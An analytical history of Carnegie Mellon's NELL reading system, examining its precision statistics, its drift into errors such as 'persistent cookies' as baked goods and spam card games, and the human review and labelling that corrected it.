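| scientist | 96% (768) | 100% (1) | 100% (404) |
| vertebrate | 100% (1,196) | 100% (1,362) | 96% (714) |
| athletePlaysForTeam | 100% (113) | 100% (304) | 100% (39) |
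| ceoOfCompany | 100% (82) | 100% (8) | 100% (9) |
| coachesTeam | 100% (196) | 100% (121) | 100% (12) |
| productType | 28% (35) | 44% (156) | 20% (195) |
| teamPlaysAgainstTeam | 96% (283) | 100% (553) | 100% (232) |
| teamPlaysSport | 100% (79) | 100% (158) | 86% (14) |
| teamWonTrophy | 88% (119) | 72% (104) | 44% (174) |

Nine of the fourteen predicates were at 92% or higher in the last period. Card games, product types and trophies were far below that, and of these three, only card games had thousands of new beliefs.

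Each percentage rests on 25 judgements at most, so changing a single judgement moves it by at least four points. The dip in cities from 92% to 80%, and the recovery to 96%, could both be sampling error. Even a score of 25 out of 25 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true precision as low as 86%, and a score of 0 out of 25 with one as high as 14%. Where NELL promoted fewer than 25 beliefs, the percentage rests on fewer judgements, and the 100% for scientists in the middle period is based on only one scientist.

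### How one category can dominate the total

A single bad category can lower pooled precision substantially when each predicate's precision is weighted by its number of promotions. In the last period, the fourteen predicates gained 7,202 beliefs, of which about 4,231, or 59%, were correct. Without card games, about 4,231 of the remaining 4,730 beliefs were correct, or 89%.

| Iterations | Plain average of the 14 predicates | Weighted by promotions | Weighted, without card games |
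|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| 23–44 | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 45–66 | 80% | 59% | 89% |

Card games count for one fourteenth of the plain average in every period. Their share of the weighted average rises from 5% in the first period to 34% in the last, because NELL promoted more than four times as many of them while promotions in cities and most other categories slowed. Without card games, weighted precision did not fall between the second and third periods.

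The weighted figures are uncertain because the samples are small. If one card game in the last period had been judged differently, the weighted total would have changed by 1.4 points. If the true precision of card games was 14%, the highest value compatible with the sample, the total would be 63% instead of 59%.

Card games explain little of the fall in the knowledge base's overall precision to 57%. They made up a third of the new beliefs in this sample but only about 3% of the 76,116 that NELL promoted in the last period. Removing all of them would raise overall precision to about 59%.

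The other 164 predicates must therefore have included many more failures. They gained about 68,900 beliefs in the last period, and the two sets of estimates together imply that only about 57% of these were correct, give or take eleven points. The figure was 89% for the sampled predicates other than card games, which was the one category of the seven chosen at random that had gone badly wrong. Some details are public about two of the failures outside the sample, baked goods and emotions.

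### Baked goods and other ambiguous words

The best-known failure began with a correct belief, that cookies are baked goods. Carlson and colleagues described how it led to a false one:

1. CPL, the module that learns text patterns, looked for phrases that occur with known baked goods. Many Web pages discuss whether "cookies are enabled in" a browser, so it learned the pattern "X are enabled in".
2. With this pattern, CPL extracted "persistent cookies" as a candidate baked good. A persistent cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer and that remains there after the browser closes.
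3. CMC, the module that judges phrases by their form, had learned from the existing baked goods that phrases ending in "cookies" usually belong in the category. It gave "persistent cookies" a high probability.
4. Two modules now supported the candidate, and the Knowledge Integrator promoted it.

If "X are enabled in" was the only pattern that matched, CPL gave the phrase a score of 0.5, and the phrase would have remained a candidate without CMC's support. But the two modules' errors were not independent, because both had learned from the word "cookies" and had no way to distinguish its two meanings.

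The exclusion rules did not help either, since NELL had not already accepted "persistent cookies" as something other than food.

The *New York Times* reported in October 2010 how the error spread beyond the ambiguous word "cookies". NELL had accepted "Internet cookies" as a baked good. People write about deleting their cookies in the same words they use about deleting computer files, so NELL classified files as baked goods too. NELL could then use any pattern that fits computer files to add more of them to the category, and CMC could learn the typical forms of their names.

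Mitchell said the cookies had started an "avalanche" of mistakes, a remark that Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010) repeated. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a short profile of the project, described a "domino effect" within the category. None of these accounts gives a count, so it is unclear how many of the items NELL classed as baked goods were really software.

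Carlson and colleagues thought that a person could have stopped the chain early. The pattern "X are enabled in" probably occurs with only a few baked goods, since people don't write, for example, that muffins are enabled in a browser. NELL could be made to look for patterns like that and ask a person about them. Some would be useful, because they lead to an unexplored part of the category. But a person can tell the useful patterns from the bad ones in seconds, and each judgment covers every phrase the pattern would have extracted. NELL could not yet ask such questions in the 67-day run.

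NELL also misclassified ambiguous words other than "cookies". The linguist Dennis Baron collected examples from NELL's public website in *It's alive! New computer learns language like a human, almost*. The designers had told NELL that Risk is a board game, and it was 91.4% confident that "security risk" is one too. It was 93.8% confident that "numbers" is a character trait, apparently because it confused two meanings of "character". It was also 87.5% confident that metaphors are tools and 50% confident that they are writers of books.

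Three of these four figures match CPL's formula, for one, three and four patterns. If they did come from CPL, "metaphors" needed one more pattern to be promoted as a tool, and "numbers" had just enough to be promoted without a second module. The 91.4% for "security risk" doesn't fit the formula for any number of patterns. It probably came from CMC, which would have detected that the phrase ends in the name of a known game.

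NELL also misclassified phrases as sports team positions because of how they ended. By 2018 it had many correct positions, such as "quarterback" and "first base", but according to Mitchell and colleagues it also treated the ending "layer" as strong evidence of a position, and so accepted "defence layer" and "cloud layer". They noted that some phrases with this ending do name positions but most do not, and that NELL had no easy way to learn this.

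They did not explain where the belief came from. It may have come from the word "player", which ends in "layer". CMC learned from word fragments, including some of five letters, so it could have picked up the ending from real positions that contain "player". Whatever the origin, retraining would have strengthened the belief, because each accepted "layer" phrase became another example of a position with that ending.

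### Card games, spam and misspellings

Carlson and colleagues blamed the errors in the card games category on a different problem, the large amount of Web spam about casinos and card games. A typical false member was "deposit casino bonuses free online list".

Spam pages often contain long strings of search terms. NELL's text-processing software labelled each word with its part of speech, and CPL used those labels to find noun phrases. A string of adjectives and nouns without a verb looks like one long noun phrase, so CPL could extract the whole string as the name of a card game. If the same string appeared with several patterns, its score rose as it would for a real game.

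The judges found 40% of the sampled card games correct in the first period, 20% in the second and none in the third. Applied to all the card games NELL promoted, the first two rates imply about 230 real card games in the first period and 110 in the second. NELL therefore ended the run with 3,608 card games, of which about nine in ten were false.

The number of new card games per period went from 584 to 552 to 2,472. Over the same time, the number of new cities fell from 4,311 to 1,002, probably because NELL had already found the easy ones. The number of real card games is also limited, but spammers can combine "casino", "bonus" and "free" in almost unlimited ways. Once NELL trained on such strings, it had a supply of new candidates that a category without these errors would have lacked.

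Carlson and colleagues did not trace the growth from one iteration to the next, so it is not certain that earlier false card games caused the later ones. The increase in the last period could also have come from a few bad patterns or page templates that NELL learned late. Both explanations involve spam, but removing the early false beliefs would have prevented most of the later ones only if the early ones caused them.

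NELL's designers did not expect badly written text to be a serious problem in general. In an interview with Claire Evans in *A computer learns the hard way*, Burr Settles of the NELL team addressed the popular joke about what would happen when NELL found 4chan, a notoriously crude message board. He said NELL already had access to such text and largely ignored it because it was too ill-formed and inconsistent.

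Spam can be just as ill-formed, but it is often very consistent, since spammers put the same strings on many pages. NELL was based on the idea that the Web states many facts many times, in different ways, so a program can learn from the overlap. Spam defeats the main safeguard of a program that relies on repetition, because the strings it repeats don't state facts.

In the same interview, Mitchell described NELL's 500 million pages as the most popular and highly referenced on the Web. Choosing popular pages would normally favour good sources, but spammers design pages to look popular to search engines.

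Search results caused a similar failure in a category of medical conditions that are not diseases. Bryan Kisiel of the NELL team explained it in a reply to Waterhaus (2011), in *Regarding the twitter interface*, a thread in NELL's online discussion group. SEAL, the module that reads lists and tables, had retrieved a page filled with common misspellings of a popular word to attract searches. The module treated the misspellings as different things in the same category, and NELL ended up with many misspellings of "pregnancy".

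A lenient judge might accept each of these, since a misspelled "pregnancy" still refers to a condition. Precision would then stay high while the category filled with copies of one member.

Another participant in the thread suggested giving NELL cleaner text, such as Wikipedia. Kisiel agreed this would be valuable, but SEAL could not search a stored collection of pages, and the team lacked the time to change that. He added that he and his colleagues saw so many ways to improve NELL that they tended not to worry much about its current mistakes.

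### Product types and trophies

The relation productType was meant to link a product to the kind of thing it is. Its precision was 28%, then 44%, then 20%. The fall from 44% to 20% is about as large as its margin of error, so there is no clear trend. Unlike card games, which got worse, product types were mostly wrong from the beginning.

Most of the errors linked a product to a related general noun. For example, NELL classed Microsoft Office as a type of PC and Photoshop as a type of graphics. The judges argued about some of these before rejecting them. "Photoshop" and "graphics" occur together in many sentences, so there is plenty of evidence that they are related but much less evidence of how they are related.

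NELL's type check on arguments did little to stop such pairs, because the designers had defined the second argument of productType only as an "item", a very general category near the top of the ontology. "PC" and "graphics" are both items, so the check accepted them.

Carlson and colleagues suggested that a more specific category of product types might help, but they did not report trying it. It would probably have prevented some of the errors, but not all. It would exclude "graphics" if NELL learned that graphics is not a type of product. It would still allow the pair of Microsoft Office and PC, because a PC is a type of product, even though Microsoft Office is not a PC.

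The accuracy of the relation teamWonTrophy fell more clearly, from 88% to 72% to 44%. The 44-point fall is almost twice the margin of error. NELL also promoted more of these beliefs in the last period than in either of the others, so the estimated number of false ones rose from 14 to 29 to 97. Carlson and colleagues gave no cause for the decline.

Errors about trophies could affect other relations. NELL had learned a rule, with a probability of 0.91, that any team that has won the Stanley Cup plays in the NHL, the North American ice hockey league. The rule is reasonable, but if NELL wrongly credited a team with the Stanley Cup, it could then place that team in the NHL too.

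### Machine-learning authors

A category can also fail because the ontology has no similar category to compare it with. By 2018 NELL was trying to learn the names of authors in machine learning. Mitchell and colleagues looked at its 1,000 most confident predictions and found precision well below 50%. Many of the errors were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut, who studies how people use computers.

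Counter-examples from categories such as city and emotion teach a program only to recognize people, or perhaps academics. To distinguish one group of computer scientists from another, it needs counter-examples from the other group.

Mitchell and colleagues suggested adding neighbouring categories whose members seldom work on machine learning, such as authors in human-computer interaction. This remedy has a weakness, because some researchers publish in both fields and a strict rule would force NELL to leave them out of one. NELL used soft constraints by then, so strong evidence for both categories could outweigh the penalty for placing someone in both.

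An example from 2010 shows how rival categories help. CMC learned that names of visual art movements, such as cubism, tend to end in "-ism". Without counter-examples, that would also have made Buddhism and journalism look like art movements. But the ontology's religions and academic fields supplied counter-examples, so CMC learned to count the beginnings "budd-" and "journ-" as evidence against an art movement.

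CMC gave each feature of a phrase a weight and added up the weights. A higher total meant a higher probability. For art movements, the ending "-ism" had a weight of 1.28 and the beginning "budd-" had a weight of −0.25, so the two together still favoured classifying Buddhism as an art movement, by 1.03. CMC used many other features, so this was not its final score. The counter-examples helped, but NELL may also have needed the exclusion check to keep Buddhism out of the category.

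### Planets, countries and emotions

Some categories went wrong after NELL had done well at them, because it did not detect when a category was complete. The solar system has eight planets, so the usual 10 to 15 seeds would have been enough to list them all at the start, leaving only planets around other stars to find. NELL kept searching, and Mitchell and colleagues reported that it proposed "counter earth", a hypothetical planet on the far side of the Sun, and "asteroid ida".

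NELL found most country names in its first few hundred iterations. By 2018, according to the same paper, it had not learned a useful new one for a year, but it was still working on the category.

A low score can also be misleading for these small categories. Mitchell and colleagues gave the relation between countries and their capitals as an example of poor performance, with accuracy well below 50% in the top 1,000 predictions. But there are only about 200 countries, so a perfect reader that listed each capital once and then had to fill the remaining 800 places would have a precision of about 20%. Alternative spellings and former capitals would raise that limit somewhat. The low figure means that most of the predictions were wrong, but it provides little evidence that NELL was bad at recognizing capitals.

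The emotion category is larger, and its decline is better documented. The October 2010 slides by Mitchell and colleagues list the earliest and latest of the 2,636 emotions NELL had collected after 100 iterations. It started with shame, guilt, regret and embarrassment. The most recent additions included "split personality", "policy relevance", "full support" and "change", but also "fierce joy" and "mild bitterness", which are at least close to emotions.

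The text patterns changed in a similar way. Early ones included "tears of X" and "pang of X". The latest included "other countries have expressed X", "concurrent resolution expressing X" and "browser with JavaScript X".

The slides don't explain how NELL got from pangs to browsers, but the lists suggest a route. "Concern" was one of the early emotions, and governments often express concern, which would have made "other countries have expressed X" look like a good pattern. Countries and parliaments also express approval and full support, and both are among the late "emotions". If NELL also accepted "support" by itself, the phrase "browser with JavaScript support" would explain the last pattern.

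Some of the decline happened because the task gets harder as a category fills up, which Mitchell and colleagues illustrated in 2018 with emotions. NELL found common emotions like gladness and loneliness early, and later it could add only obscure ones such as "cavilingness", along with some phrases that were not emotions. NELL also drifted in this category, learning from its mistakes as if they were correct, and the published lists are too short to separate the two effects.

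### Predicates that stayed accurate

Record labels are the best example of a category that stayed accurate in 2010. NELL promoted 3,022 of them, and all 75 in the judges' samples were correct, which puts their precision for the whole run at 95% or higher. Scientists and vertebrates did nearly as well. Carlson and colleagues did not explain why NELL did well on these categories but badly on card games.

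For 2018, Mitchell and colleagues reported precision well above 95% for rivers, body parts and physiological conditions. That figure covers the 1,000 most confident predictions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2010 figures for randomly chosen beliefs.

Rivers have two advantages over the categories that failed. There are many thousands of them, so NELL could fill a list of 1,000 without running out. Their names also have useful endings. Kisiel told Waterhaus that CMC had learned to look for "river", "creek" and "brook". The same method produced "cloud layer" as a sports position, but most phrases that end in "creek" are names of watercourses. CMC had no way of identifying the reliable endings in advance, so its success depended partly on how people name things.

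Several of the accurate relations in the 2010 table had also almost stopped growing. Precision for ceoOfCompany was 100% throughout, but NELL promoted 82 instances in the first 22 iterations and only 17 in the next 44, so it had few later chances to make mistakes or learn from them.

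## Six months without correction, then the first human review in June 2010

After the 67 days, NELL's designers let it keep running, and nobody removed its errors for the next couple of months. After six months, NELL had collected about a third of a million instances of "a few hundred" categories and relations. The designers estimated that 71% of these beliefs were correct. These figures come from the project's overview page as it stood on 6 October 2010, which History of Information quotes.

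NELL had improved substantially on three quarters of its predicates, which it read with 90% to 99% precision. It had become inaccurate on the remaining quarter, and precision on many of those was only 25% to 60%. The designers wrote that they were still trying to understand why NELL got better at reading some types of information and less accurate at others.

The overall figure of 71% was only slightly below the 74% at the end of the 67 days, partly because the older beliefs still made up most of the total. If "a third of a million" means 333,000, NELL had added about 91,000 beliefs since then, and the two percentages imply that about 64% of these were correct. This estimate is very rough, because if the true overall figure was 68%, only 53% of the new beliefs were correct. It is therefore unclear whether the accuracy of new beliefs was still falling.

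The uncorrected period was also shorter than six months, probably between four and five. NELL started on 12 January, and its designers began their reviews in June, less than five months later. Mitchell and colleagues date the first review to iteration 100, and Carlson's thesis, which he wrote up in May, already describes a review at that iteration. Even during the uncorrected period, people were approving or rejecting the inference rules that NELL proposed.

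### What the reviewers did

From June, the designers held a review session every few weeks and spent about five minutes on each category and relation, checking whether NELL was learning to read it fairly correctly. If not, they labelled the most blatant errors, and NELL then trained on these labels along with the examples it had labelled itself.

In their October 2010 slides, Mitchell and colleagues describe the first review in more detail. The ontology had 182 predicates by then. About 75% needed little or no correction, and the designers estimated their precision at 90% to 100%. The other 45 needed major corrections because their precision "over recent iterations" was far below 90%. For these, the reviewers could give "quick feedback" by deleting everything after a chosen iteration. They also labelled some negative examples, which are phrases or pairs that do not belong to the predicate.

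A reviewer could not read all of a typical predicate's beliefs in five minutes. The 182 predicates had 333,000 beliefs, an average of about 1,800 each, and at two seconds per belief a reviewer could read only 150. But a reviewer who reads the beliefs in the order NELL learned them can find roughly where they go wrong, as in the emotion category, without reading them all.

The review Carlson describes in his thesis was very probably the first of these sessions. His collaborator removed about 82,000 category beliefs, around a quarter of everything NELL had collected.

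Bulk deletion also removes some correct beliefs, but this can be worthwhile for a program that trains on its own beliefs, because it is likely to find a correct belief about a common thing again, while a false belief may support bad patterns. Marking errors one at a time keeps the correct beliefs but leaves the many errors that the reviewer has no time to find.

### How much work it was

Carnegie Mellon University told the public that every two weeks the team "spends a few minutes scanning for errors". The designers' own figure of five minutes was for each predicate, so a full round took much longer:

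| Ontology | Predicates | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| The 67-day run | 178 | 14.8 hours |
| First review, iteration 100 | 182 | 15.2 hours |
| 18 October 2010 | 490 | 40.8 hours |

If the "few hundred" predicates on the overview page numbered 300, a round would have taken about 25 hours. The university's description is accurate for one predicate but understates the work of a whole round by a factor of roughly 180 to 490.

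The sources also differ on how often reviews took place. They happened every two weeks according to the *New York Times*, as extracted in Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), "every few weeks" according to the overview page, and every ten iterations according to the October slides. NELL went from iteration 100 to 160 between about the start of June and 18 October, so ten iterations took a little over three weeks on average.

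On that schedule, there were six or seven rounds by mid-October. They would have taken about 90 to 290 hours in total, depending on how quickly the ontology grew and whether the reviewers spent five minutes on every predicate. Even a 15-hour round every three weeks averages more than 40 minutes a day, well above the 10 to 15 minutes that Carlson and colleagues had planned.

This was still little work for a knowledge base of that size. In the first review, the collaborator removed about 90 beliefs per minute over a 15-hour round. But NELL was no longer learning almost by itself. Mitchell acknowledged this to the *New York Times*, saying that his ideal was a system that needed no human assistance, but "we're not there yet."

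### Could deletion explain the rise to 87%?

In July 2010, the knowledge base had an average precision of approximately 87% in a spot test, up from 71% before the reviews. Deleting false beliefs raises precision immediately, even if the program learns nothing from the deletion, so the increase alone does not show that a little human correction had made NELL a much better reader.

The counts from the first review give an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose 71% of 333,000 beliefs were correct beforehand. The collaborator then removed about 6,000 marked errors and 76,000 beliefs in bulk. If 25% of the beliefs discarded in bulk were correct, which is the low end of the range for weak predicates, the precision of what remained was:

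(0.71 × 333,000 − 0.25 × 76,000) / (333,000 − 82,000) ≈ 0.87

If 42.5% of them (the middle of the range) were correct, precision rose to about 81%, and if 60% were correct, it rose to about 76%. Deletion alone could therefore account for between a third and all of the reported rise.

NELL also added new beliefs before the spot test. It had about 251,000 beliefs left after the first deletion. In slides for their talk at the AAAI conference, held on 11 to 15 July, close to the time of the test, Carlson and colleagues gave the total as 314,000, about 63,000 more.

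For 87% of all 314,000 beliefs to be correct, about 89% of these additions had to be correct, even on the most favourable assumption above, compared with 57% in the last third of the 67-day run. If the beliefs discarded in bulk were 42.5% correct, even perfect additions would have left the total slightly below 87%.

Later reviews could have made up the difference, since the reviewers repeated their check every ten iterations and had probably removed more errors before the test. NELL may also have read the weak predicates better after the reviewers returned them to an earlier, cleaner state and supplied negative examples. The counts are also inexact because the six-month total is rounded. Still, by this calculation, 87% looks high for the share of all stored beliefs that were correct.

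### A possible change of measure

The two percentages may also differ because they measured different things. On the overview page, the 71% is the estimated precision "of the beliefs" NELL had added. The 87% is the "average precision" of the knowledge base "over all categories and relations". The designers may therefore have pooled all beliefs for the first figure and averaged the precision of each category and relation for the second.

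The six-month figures allow a test of how much this matters. Suppose the strong three quarters of the predicates had a precision of 95% and the weak quarter had 42.5%, roughly the midpoints of the two ranges. For 71% of all beliefs to be correct, the weak quarter's share of the beliefs, w, must satisfy:

95 × (1 − w) + 42.5 × w = 71

This gives w ≈ 0.46, so a quarter of the predicates held nearly half of the beliefs. The average over predicates was higher than 71%:

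0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 42.5 ≈ 82

By this measure NELL was already at about 82% before the first review, and the rise to 87% was five points instead of sixteen. The result depends on where in the two ranges the predicates really were:

| Precision of strong and weak predicates | Weak quarter's share of beliefs | Average over predicates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 25% (low ends) | 29% | 74% |
| 95% and 42.5% (midpoints) | 46% | 82% |
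| 99% and 60% (high ends) | 72% | 89% |

Using the high end of each range, the average before the reviews was above the July figure. The true average could also have been outside the range in the table, because only "many" of the weak predicates were between 25% and 60%.

Mitchell and colleagues used recent iterations to estimate the precision of the 45 predicates that needed major correction. NELL's stored beliefs also included older ones, which were mostly better. If the estimated range described only recent extractions, the precision of the weak predicates' stored beliefs may have been nearer its high end. If that precision was 60% and the strong predicates were at 95%, the average was already 86%.

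The weak predicates could plausibly have held that many beliefs. On the midpoint assumption, the 45 weak predicates had about 3,400 beliefs each and the others about 1,300. NELL had already collected thousands of card games and emotions, for example. The two measures of accuracy had also differed in the last third of the 67-day run, when the average for the 14 sampled predicates was 80% and the figure for all new beliefs was 57%.

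The wording suggests a change of measure, but there is some evidence against one. In their October slides, Mitchell and colleagues plot 90%, 75%, 71% and 87% on one chart labeled "precision of extracted KB" (knowledge base). The first two correspond to pooled figures from the 67-day run, so the chart shows all four as the same quantity. "Over all categories and relations" might also just mean "overall". But the label is weak evidence about the sampling method, because the designers could have put two kinds of precision on one chart without noticing. Part of the rise probably did come from a change of measure, though nobody can confirm this without the spot-test data.

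### What a better test would have needed

The designers did not report how many beliefs they checked in the spot test, or how they chose them. If they had randomly sampled 100 beliefs before the reviews and 100 after, the 16-point rise would have had a margin of error of about 11 points. With samples of 50, and a spot test could easily have been that small, the margin would have been almost 16 points, nearly as large as the rise.

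The designers also didn't run a version without corrections for comparison. They could have copied the knowledge base before the first review, let the copy keep growing without corrections, and had judges check new beliefs from both versions without knowing which was which. This would have separated the effect of the reviews from that of other changes, such as new predicates, which tend to start with easy facts.

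A second copy could have received the deletions but not the negative examples. If its new beliefs had been as accurate as those of the fully corrected version, the benefit would have come from the deletions, and NELL would have learned little from the negative examples. Running three versions would have taken a lot of computing, though a few dozen iterations might have been enough.

The first reviews do not seem to have fixed the weak predicates. At the July conference, Carlson and colleagues reported that NELL was populating 65% to 75% of its predicates well and that the others were "receiving significant correction". The share was the same in October, after several rounds of review. However, the ontology had grown from 182 predicates to 490 by then, so the reviewers may have repaired some predicates while new ones went wrong.

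By then the press had begun to apply the 87% figure more broadly. The Kurzweil Library's *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010), a summary of the *New York Times* article, applied it to the 390,000 facts that NELL had learned "to date", about 76,000 more than in July. The summary did not mention the spot test.

In slides from March 2011, Mitchell and colleagues reported that the knowledge base held 533,000 beliefs and was "approx 85% correct". If that figure and the 87% both refer to all stored beliefs, about 82% of the net additions since July were correct. That is much higher than the 57% for the last third of the 67-day run, but the 82% and 57% are not directly comparable because reviewers had already removed some of the errors made after July. By March, NELL was doing well on three quarters of its predicates, about the same proportion as before the first review, and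 the rest were still receiving significant correction.

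## Human correction after 2010: how much there was, and who gave it

Carlson and colleagues had planned for 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, but the review rounds of mid-2010 took far longer. They wanted NELL to ask people about doubtful text patterns, such as "X are enabled in", because so little time would be enough only if each answer corrected many facts at once. They cited earlier work by Druck, Settles and McCallum, in which people needed much less time when they labelled features such as patterns instead of single examples.

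NELL's designers, Mitchell and colleagues, later counted the individual beliefs that people marked as wrong, which is a less efficient kind of feedback. People may also have labelled some patterns, but there is no published count of these.

### 85,088 labels in 58 months

From January 2010 to November 2014, people gave NELL 85,088 negative labels, an average of 1,467 a month, or about 48 a day. How long this took depends on how many correct beliefs a person had to read to find a wrong one. If reading a belief takes two seconds and one in five is wrong, each label takes ten seconds, and 48 labels take eight minutes. NELL's designers had planned on 10 to 15 minutes a day, which works out to 12 to 19 seconds per label. On average, then, NELL got about as much help as they had planned, or slightly less.

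The help was spread very unevenly. NELL received 31% of it in iterations 100 to 166, which ran roughly from June through October 2010. The table's dates and daily rates are estimates, and its last column assumes ten seconds per label.

| Period | Negative labels | Labels per day | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 58 months | 85,088 | 48 | 8 |
| June to October 2010 | 26,400 | 170 | 29 |
| November 2010 to November 2014 | 58,700 | 40 | 7 |

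The estimate of 29 minutes a day for 2010 is somewhat below the 40 minutes or more implied by the reviewers' schedule of five minutes per predicate. Both estimates are well above the planned amount, but the later figure is below it.

Mitchell and colleagues also reported an average of 2.4 labels per predicate per month. They seem to have divided by the 607 predicates NELL had in late 2014, although it had only 182 at the first review. The true monthly rate was between 11 and 29 labels per predicate in the busy months of 2010, depending on how quickly the ontology grew from 182 predicates to 490, and about two in later months.

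The papers differ on which iterations the total of 85,088 covers. The 2015 paper gives the period as 58 months and "866 iterations", but elsewhere it gives the number of completed iterations as 886, so 866 is probably a typo. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues gave the same total for the first 802 iterations, which NELL must have completed several months before November 2014.

The figure of 802 seems to come from a bar label in the chart that appears in both papers. Each bar covers 78 iterations, and the first, labelled 100, covers iterations 100 to 177. If the other labels also mark where a bar begins, the bar labelled 802 runs to iteration 879, close to the 886 of November 2014. The monthly average of 1,467 also matches the total of 85,088 only if the period is 58 months. The total therefore very probably covers the whole period up to November 2014. For later iterations, the 2018 paper gives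 no count and says only that the distribution was very similar.

### What the total leaves out

The total cannot include the beliefs that reviewers deleted in bulk. In the first review alone, a reviewer deleted about 76,000 category beliefs this way, nearly three times the number of labels from iterations 100 to 166. The same reviewer marked 5,762 category beliefs as errors one by one, which would be about a fifth of those labels. People therefore changed the knowledge base in 2010 much more than the label count suggests.

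It also leaves out work on the ontology. By late 2014, a component called OntExt had added 62 relations, such as one between drugs and their side effects. OntExt grouped phrases that often linked members of two categories, and a trained classifier then screened the proposed relations. People did a final check by hand before NELL began to learn a relation. The bad relations they rejected never produced beliefs that needed labels.

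Human labels covered little of what NELL had learned. Even if each label had applied to a different high-confidence belief, they would have covered only about 4% of the 2 million that NELL held in November 2014. If one in ten of those beliefs was wrong, there were 200,000 errors, more than twice as many as people had marked in almost five years. Labelling could greatly improve the whole knowledge base only if NELL learned from each label to avoid other errors.

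### From one reviewer to visitors and followers

During the first two years, members of the project gave most of the feedback. In January 2011, Bryan Kisiel of the NELL team wrote in *Thoughts on Watson?* (Danforth, 2011), another thread in NELL's online discussion group, that one person had periodically reviewed ten iterations' worth of learning. He said the burden had become too great, so the team had made a sudden push to build a new feedback system with its own user interface.

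The team already had a possible source of corrections in NELL's Twitter audience. By October 2010, NELL was posting its new beliefs there, according to Popular Science's *AI Tweets “Little Beetles Is An Arthropod,” and Other Facts* (2010). One correct belief was that "dem franchise boys" is a music artist (Dem Franchize Boyz were a hip-hop group). People replied to these posts, but in January 2011 NELL did not yet receive the replies. Kisiel wrote that the team was collecting them until it could use them.

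According to the 2015 paper, outsiders who visited NELL's website were by then providing "much" of the feedback. The 2018 paper changed this to "most" and added NELL's Twitter followers as a source. Neither paper gives separate counts for team members, visitors and followers, or compares the accuracy of their labels.

Outsiders' accuracy matters a great deal when most of the beliefs they judge are true. Suppose visitors look at 1,000 beliefs, of which 800 are true, and judge each one correctly 80% of the time. They mark 160 of the 200 false beliefs as wrong, but also 160 of the 800 true ones, so half of their negative labels are mistaken. Asking several people about each belief and following the majority would help, as long as they make their mistakes independently:

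| People asked per belief | False beliefs marked wrong | True beliefs marked wrong | Share of negative labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 3 | 179 | 83 | 68% |
| 5 | 188 | 46 | 80% |

Real visitors may have done better than this, since they could label only beliefs they were sure about. "Cloud layer" is obviously not a sports position, but few people know whether a particular phrase names a species of beetle.

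### What a label did

A negative label marked a belief as false and also became a training example. Mitchell and colleagues list the website's labels among the data NELL's modules learned from, alongside the original seeds and NELL's own beliefs.

How far this prevented similar errors probably depended on the module. If someone had marked "persistent cookies" as not being a baked good, CPL, the module that learned text patterns, would have had a counter-example to the pattern "X are enabled in". This could have been enough to discredit the pattern, because few real baked goods occur with it. The correction would have had much less effect on CMC, the module that classified phrases by their form. Most phrases that end in "cookies" do name baked goods, so one counter-example would hardly have changed the weight of that ending, and CMC could still have accepted "session cookies" as a baked good.

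In the Danforth thread, Kisiel explained that NELL could make good use of a plain "wrong" label for a category, but for a relation it usually needed the reason the belief was wrong. His example was the belief that a screwdriver is a type of pest, in a relation between animals. Marking a screwdriver as not an animal helped NELL much more than rejecting the pair, because the corrected category applies to every relation that requires an animal, while rejecting the pair removes only one belief.

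Some beliefs were also hard to label because NELL and the reader used words in different senses. NELL had classed rabbits as a kind of pest, which the team considered correct. But NELL was treating pests as insects, so the team had to create a new type of label for beliefs that are wrong only in certain contexts. Kisiel expected more trouble once NELL handled synonyms. If it learned that Manhattan is also called the Big Apple, it might produce the belief that Apple owns New York's garbage trucks. A reader would reject this, and NELL could then wrongly infer that Manhattan doesn't own them.

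### Did a correction remove the beliefs derived from an error?

When a person labeled a belief as wrong, the label probably did not directly remove the other beliefs that NELL had derived from it. Neither of Mitchell and colleagues' papers describes such a step, and within a single iteration NELL reconsidered only the beliefs directly linked to the one that had changed.

Two of the rules that NELL learned in 2010 show what this means. By the first, a team that has won the Stanley Cup plays in the NHL. By the second, an athlete who plays for a team is in that team's league. Suppose NELL wrongly believes that a college team won the Stanley Cup, and has concluded that the team and its players are in the NHL. If a person then corrects the trophy:

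1. The false belief about the trophy goes, and the first rule no longer supports the team's place in the NHL.
2. If nothing else supports that belief, NELL can lower its confidence in it or delete it.
3. In a later iteration, the second rule no longer places the players in the NHL, and NELL can reconsider each of them.

The chain can fail at the second step. If CPL has meanwhile learned a bad pattern from the false NHL team, that pattern alone may now support the belief that the players are in the NHL, and the belief then remains after the original error is gone.

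In 2010 even the second step was probably missing, because NELL does not seem to have deleted beliefs by itself that early. So the heaviest period of human feedback probably came before NELL could withdraw the consequences of an error. Reviewers could remove some of those consequences through bulk deletion, but an error could also affect other predicates, as in the hockey example.

### Letting NELL ask the questions

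By January 2011, the team wanted NELL to identify where it needed help because, as Kisiel put it, "we can't keep up with trying to keep an eye on everything". From 2012, Saulo Pedro and Estevam Hruschka, who had helped to build NELL, developed a version of this idea called Conversing Learning, in which a program puts questions to people in online communities and uses the answers to supervise its own learning. It combines active learning, in which a program selects which examples should be labelled, with methods for automatic question answering.

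Pedro and Hruschka then worked with Ana Paula Appel to apply this kind of self-checking to NELL's stored facts, in *Autonomously reviewing and validating the knowledge base of a never-ending learning system* (2013). Reviewers spent most of their time finding errors, so asking people in public could have reduced their work considerably. They had to read five beliefs for every error, so a program that could pick out the false ones would cut their reading by four fifths.

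To ask people about its doubtful beliefs, NELL had to identify them, which was difficult. Its confidence scores were a poor guide because a phrase that matched several bad patterns received a high score. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that NELL still had no component for evaluating its own performance. They had tested algorithms that estimated the accuracy of NELL's modules from how often the modules agreed, and for 15 categories these estimates were on average within 0.01 of the true accuracy. NELL could use such estimates to choose which categories to ask about, but not to identify which beliefs within them were false.

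There is little evidence that answers from social media changed NELL's beliefs much. The 85,088 labels are not broken down by whether NELL had asked for them, and neither of Mitchell and colleagues' papers reports how often people's answers were right. In *Raising a Computer*, a talk with data up to November 2014, Mitchell listed "Make NELL a conversational agent on Twitter" as the eleventh of twelve steps in NELL's education.

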